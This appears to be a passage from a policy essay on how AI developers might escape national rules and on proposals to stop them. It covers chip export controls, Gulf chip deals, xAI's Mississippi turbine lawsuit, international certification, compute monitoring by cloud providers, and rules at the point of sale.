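- In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote use of a chip as well as its export.
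- The same month, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to China itself.

The House bill addresses the actual gap because it would control how the chips are used. Selling H200s to China weakens the motive for renting abroad, but it also gives up part of what the controls were meant to achieve. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips. This helps against smuggling but does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve customers in China.

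### Chips with conditions in the Gulf

The United States has more control over chips before they leave the country than afterwards. The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on American chips, so they have had to accept American terms.

Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024, G42 agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei. The US and Emirati governments backed an accompanying agreement on security and on who could use the technology. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first large project is OpenAI's Stargate UAE. American companies were to run much of the campus's capacity, and the Emirates promised to stop the technology from being diverted. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips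 if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

These terms are a kind of market-access condition in reverse, because the seller's government sets the rules for the buyer. They are easiest to enforce while the buyer still wants more chips, because the US government can refuse the next licence. The published conditions cover China, security and diversion, but they do not require anyone to test the models trained on the chips. A developer could therefore meet them all and still face lighter safety rules in Abu Dhabi than in Brussels.

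War has made the Gulf less attractive for data centres than its building times suggest. Iran has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and by one estimate the price of $100 million of war insurance in the region rose nineteen-fold to $5 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculated that returns in the Emirates would be 3.5% above those in the United States before adjusting for the effects of war. With a six-month delay and higher building and insurance costs, they would be 1.7% below, and under a longer war 7.8% below.

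### xAI's turbines on the Mississippi side

Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas turbines that power it across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Both states must follow the federal Clean Air Act, but each carries it out through its own plans and permits, much as each country enforces international standards through its own authorities.

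A large new source of pollution needs a permit before construction, and the permit must require the best available pollution controls. According to the *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator in July 2025 that it wanted to run portable turbines while awaiting a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later, the regulator agreed that the turbines were exempt as long as they stayed on trailers and left within 12 months. It also "implore[d]" the company to keep emissions down because the local air was already poor.

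| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August to December 2025 | xAI installs 27 turbines in Southaven |
| 10 March 2026 | Mississippi's permit board approves 41 permanent turbines |
| 14 April 2026 | NAACP sues over the 27 turbines |
| 15 June 2026 | US Justice Department asks the court to dismiss the case |
| 19 October 2026 | Court refuses the Justice Department's request |
| 30 October 2026 | Court refuses xAI's own request to dismiss |
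| November 2026 | Permit board upholds its March decision after a hearing |

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) puts the capacity of the 27 turbines at 495 megawatts or more and alleges that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A plant like this legally counts as a major source at 250 tons a year. The complaint argues that Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for temporary equipment. Federal standards also treat a turbine on a trailer as stationary if it doesn't move while running.

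Judge Debra Brown agreed on the central legal point, ruling that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. The permanent plant has a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Opponents appealed against its permit because xAI was not required to pay for offsetting cuts in pollution nearby, but the board upheld the permit in November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*).

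xAI may have chosen Mississippi for its regulator, but this is uncertain. The company had already run 35 turbines without permits at its first Memphis data centre, according to the NAACP, so enforcement in Tennessee had not been strict. Land, gas supply or local opposition in Memphis could also explain the choice. The case is better evidence that enforcement was permissive than that xAI moved because of it. Mississippi's regulator interpreted its rules as allowing a generous exemption, and the federal government, which is supposed to back up state enforcement, tried to end the lawsuit.

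The case survived because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a press release from one of the groups representing the NAACP, quotes the court's finding that no "fairly possible" reading of the Act lets the government dismiss such a suit on its own. Citizen suits work roughly like port inspections of ships, in that both let someone other than the permissive authority enforce the rules.

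The penalties, however, are small compared with the value of the time saved. The Act allows a fine of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one that lasts a year. If opening a 100-megawatt data centre a year late costs $550 million, the same delay to 495 megawatts costs about $2.7 billion at that rate. A company that expected only the fine would be far better off starting the turbines and disputing the permit later. An order to switch them off would change that calculation, and the NAACP asked for one in May 2026.

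## Proposals to keep AI developers from escaping shared rules

When Mississippi exempted xAI's turbines, opponents could still sue under a federal law. There is no comparable higher law for challenging a country that lets AI developers work without oversight. Researchers have therefore looked at how other countries could put pressure on the host government, the company that runs the computers, or sales of the finished model.

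### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would work in four steps:

- Governments agree on minimum safety standards, and each writes them into its own law.
- The organisation audits each country's law and its ability to enforce it, then certifies the countries that pass.
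- Certified countries refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones, including goods that AI from those countries helped to make.
- They also stop exporting AI chips and other essential inputs to uncertified countries.

To pass, a country might have to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. A licensed data centre could not rent chips to an unlicensed developer. The country's own regulator would inspect its companies, so developers would not have to show trade secrets to an international body. A small country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to do the monitoring.

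Much of the design comes from ICAO and IMO, which audit governments but leave punishment to their members. If a country's aviation oversight falls short of ICAO standards, the US aviation authority can bar its airlines, and ports can detain ships from a badly run registry. The other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and publishes "grey" and "black" lists of countries with weak controls. Its reviewers examine each country's laws and also assess its results against 11 outcomes. A similar test for AI could expose permissive enforcement, which the Basel Committee's reviews of legal texts cannot do.

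The scheme depends on members' willingness to impose the trade bans. Suppose banning an uncertified country's AI would cost each member €100 million a year in lost trade. Each member benefits if the others impose the ban, but would rather avoid the cost itself. Trager and colleagues suggest revoking the certificate of any member that fails to impose the ban. If the certificate is worth €1 billion a year in trade, the member does better to impose the ban and lose the €100 million.

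However, the certificate's value depends on who else belongs. If a few large markets left, its value might drop below €100 million, and the remaining members would start to leave too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this danger.

As evidence that such regimes work, they cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement in safety. They also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but concede that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

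AI certifiers would have less agreement on standards and less conclusive tests than aviation inspectors. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposals for international agreements would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They also cite a 2024 warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Even a country with honest, competent inspectors could therefore be unable to show that its developers' models were safe.

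The import ban is probably the weakest part. A model's file does not normally show where a developer trained it, so a company could train a model in an uncertified country, adjust it slightly in a certified one and sell it as a local product. Timber certifiers face a similar problem and trace wood from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues want regulators to be able to check that a training run took place on the declared hardware. If regulators refused any model without records of its training, a developer evading the ban would at least have to forge them. Tracing the AI behind ordinary goods looks much harder, since the designers of a car may have used a dozen models.

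Trade law may be another obstacle. Trager and colleagues think it would allow the restrictions, because it has exceptions for public safety and national security. But China has challenged American chip controls that rely on the security argument. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 that the controls broke rules against discriminating between trading partners and restricting the quantity of goods traded (Jaffe 2026).

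*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls international institutions of this kind a popular proposal in the literature, but no government has set one up. In Scholefield and colleagues' review, some researchers consider new treaties and institutions infeasible for now and would rather strengthen voluntary codes and existing bodies. Scholefield and colleagues themselves want a stronger treaty that would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause dangerous development.

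Researchers have begun to grade countries without waiting for a treaty. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes indicators for whether countries recognize foreign certificates, conduct joint investigations and enforce rules against foreign AI providers. But it relies on public searches, which are better at finding laws than at showing whether they are enforced.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

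In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that the companies that run large data centres protect models from theft, keep records, verify what their customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work to combat money laundering.

A provider would check the identity of any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model. From data that it largely collects already for billing and maintenance, it could tell whether the customer was training a model or serving users. It could also estimate the amount of computing:

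*operations* = *chips* × *peak speed* × *average utilisation* × *time*

Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds). Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed on average:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 40% × 5.2 million ≈ 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above that level. Heim and colleagues built their plan for the United States on that order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

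The customer might try to stay under the threshold by using one provider for 30 days and another for the next 30, so that each records only half the total. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to measure the rate of computing as well as the total, and perhaps to share information with each other. Providers would also have to keep updating their checks, because customers could disguise their work and the signs of a large training run will change as methods do.

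Providers could do this much without reading a customer's code or data, but they could not tell what data the customer had trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test. Secure hardware might eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but this was still unproven in commercial use in 2024.

The scheme also relies on providers to report their own customers. Google trains models in its own data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic have close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. A provider that profits from a developer's progress has a reason to help hide the developer's violations. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a whistleblower programme, a register of chips, and perhaps operating licences that a provider could lose.

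They also warn that if one country acted alone, computing providers and the developers who rent from them might move to countries with lighter rules. Developers with the riskiest projects would have the most reason to leave. Some governments might encourage this to attract investment, much as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. An American rule could still cover many of the largest data centres abroad, because American companies run them, but foreign customers might then switch to local providers for fear that the US government would see their data.

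To prevent this, Heim and colleagues suggest a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to countries that supervised their providers. The club would have this power only while the United States and its allies led in chipmaking, and the lost sales could weaken that lead.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a later assessment, is more positive about the domestic part of the plan than the international part. It rates customer checks and providers' usage data as strong fits for domestic regulation. It points to FATF's peer reviews, which need no treaty, as a model for harmonising them across borders, but cautions that such comparisons have significant limitations. One is that FATF's reviews have force partly because a country with bad results may lose easy access to American banks. Peer reviews of data-centre oversight would need a comparable penalty, and the obvious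 candidate is again restricting the supply of chips.

### Rules that follow the product

Rules that apply where a model is sold or used, like those in the AI Act, do not require a global body or help from the country where the developer is based. But they give a regulator little power over a model that nobody sells in its market.

A developer may use a model only inside the company, to write code or design its successor, which leaves the regulator no sale to forbid. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether designing the next product counts as essential. A regulator could test the successor when it went on sale, but that would be too late to prevent an accident during internal use or testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

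Trager and colleagues warn that determined governments can steal models, and that running a model takes far less computing than training it. Many groups that could never train a frontier model could therefore run a stolen one. Europe could punish the original developer for poor security if the developer did business there, but the thief would have no reason to seek access to the European market.

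Open-weight models are a mixed case. A company that builds a European product on one must still follow European rules, but private users can keep their copies to themselves. Someone outside Europe could also use the model to plan a cyberattack on a European hospital without selling anything in Europe.

Even for commercial products, it matters which company the rule covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and the companies that adapt the developer's technology. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the adapting companies can make the final product less safe.

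### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game played in turns. A government decides whether to regulate, a company complies or evades, and the government then either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. The company can also leave the market.

An invented example shows how a company and a government each choose based on what they expect the other to do. A company earns €50 million a year in a country, and complying with its AI rule would cost €20 million. If the government cracked down, the company would pay a €10 million fine and then comply, leaving it with €20 million. The crackdown would cost the government €5 million and prevent €15 million of harm, so the company should expect it. It would therefore do better to comply from the start and keep €30 million.

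If the crackdown would cost €25 million, perhaps because investigators had to trace computers abroad, the government would tolerate evasion and the company would keep the full €50 million. If compliance cost €60 million and the crackdown were still cheap, the company would leave. A government that expected a rule to be costly and have little effect might not regulate.

With many countries involved, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes. Countries might keep different rules and tolerate some evasion, agree on common rules, or end up following the rules of one strict market. They might also insist on their own rules so firmly that companies have to build separate products or leave some markets.

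Lancieri and colleagues call the mildest of these outcomes "benign fragmentation", in which the EU might protect consumers more strictly than the United States while companies keep operating in both. They argue that this respects countries' different values and can work well when compliance is fairly cheap and companies do not depend heavily on economies of scale.

This argument is good when the country that chooses a rule also bears the consequences. If a government tolerates biased hiring software, most of the people harmed are the country's own job applicants. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because people in other countries would share the danger without any say in the rule. Frontier training also has large economies of scale, although developers can vary their paperwork by country.

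Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to guard their independence over matters such as compute and training data, and to cooperate selectively with allies. They think neither global harmonisation nor a Brussels effect is likely in the short to medium term. They also worry that companies will capture regulators and harmonise rules on their own terms. They describe Ireland's privacy regulator as captured, which fits its slow early record better than its later fines.

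### Countries that would not join

Certification would require governments to let outsiders judge their laws and enforcement. According to the British think tank Chatham House, China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model parameters and training processes. The United States sees no reason to bind its industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home.

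Trager and colleagues try to answer this objection by having each country inspect its own companies. But the certifier would then depend on national regulators who might be lenient or have something to hide. Direct foreign inspection would give more assurance but would compromise secrecy and sovereignty more.

A government could also take a project out of the scheme by putting it under military control, because the proposal covers only civilian AI. Schwab and colleagues note that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

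Chatham House reports that many developing countries care more about getting chips, data and models than about writing strict rules. Certification would threaten to withhold those resources. Trager and colleagues propose offering these countries help with monitoring, a share of AI's benefits and representation on the board. But they also consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, to keep those countries in. A small country might then have to choose between accepting rules written mostly by others and losing its supply of chips.

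Large countries are harder to pressure, as FATF's experience shows. AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes horizontal review of gatekeepers technical compliance related to corruption* describes a review of members' rules for "gatekeepers", professionals such as lawyers and accountants who can help criminals hide money. Over half of the members scored above 80%, but the seven that scored below 50% represented more than half of the world's GDP. Seven countries can reach that share only if they include the United States, which is not going to cut off its own access to its banks.

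The imbalance in AI is greater still, because so much of the world's compute and chip design is American. If the United States stayed out, the members would lose their main means of punishing others, and a ban on uncertified AI would deprive the members of most leading models. If China stayed out as well, they would have few frontier models left to use. The club could put a lot of pressure on a small country with a data centre if the United States were a member, but it could do little to a United States that stayed out.

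A narrow agreement may have better prospects. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. Trager and colleagues' design would allow a short list of global standards, with stricter ones among allies. But governments can agree that a danger exists more easily than they can open their developers' records to each other. Chatham House thinks durable governance may emerge only after a crisis.

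### One uncertified country with one large cluster

If a country joined no scheme, enforced no AI rules and hosted a cluster of 100,000 chips, a developer there could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days at the speeds used above. Other countries' options would depend on what happened to the model.

| Use of the model | Certification | Duties on cloud providers | Rules at the place of sale |
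|---|---|---|---|
| Sold abroad | Members ban it if they can trace its origin | A foreign operator's home government can order it to report or stop the training | The developer complies or loses the sales |
| Used only inside the company | Members withhold new chips | Same | No effect |
| Published as open weights | Members withhold chips and ban products built on the model, but copies spread | Same, but only before publication | Companies selling products built on it must comply, while private users escape |

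Withholding new chips would work slowly because the chips already installed would keep working. Even if those chips lasted only three years, the cluster could complete 37 training runs of that size, although it would fall behind newer clusters elsewhere.

Much would depend on who ran the cluster. If an American company ran it, the US government could order the company to identify the developer and cut off its access. The host government might respond by seizing the data centre, as Russia kept airliners leased from foreign companies. If a local company ran the cluster, it would have no duty to report to anyone abroad.

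The other countries would have had far more influence before the chips arrived. They could have sold the chips in batches of 10,000 and required an inspection before each delivery. With only the first batch, the same training run would take about 290 days, long enough for inspectors to notice it and stop the next shipment. The plan would fail if a supplier outside the club were willing to sell the country the other 90,000.
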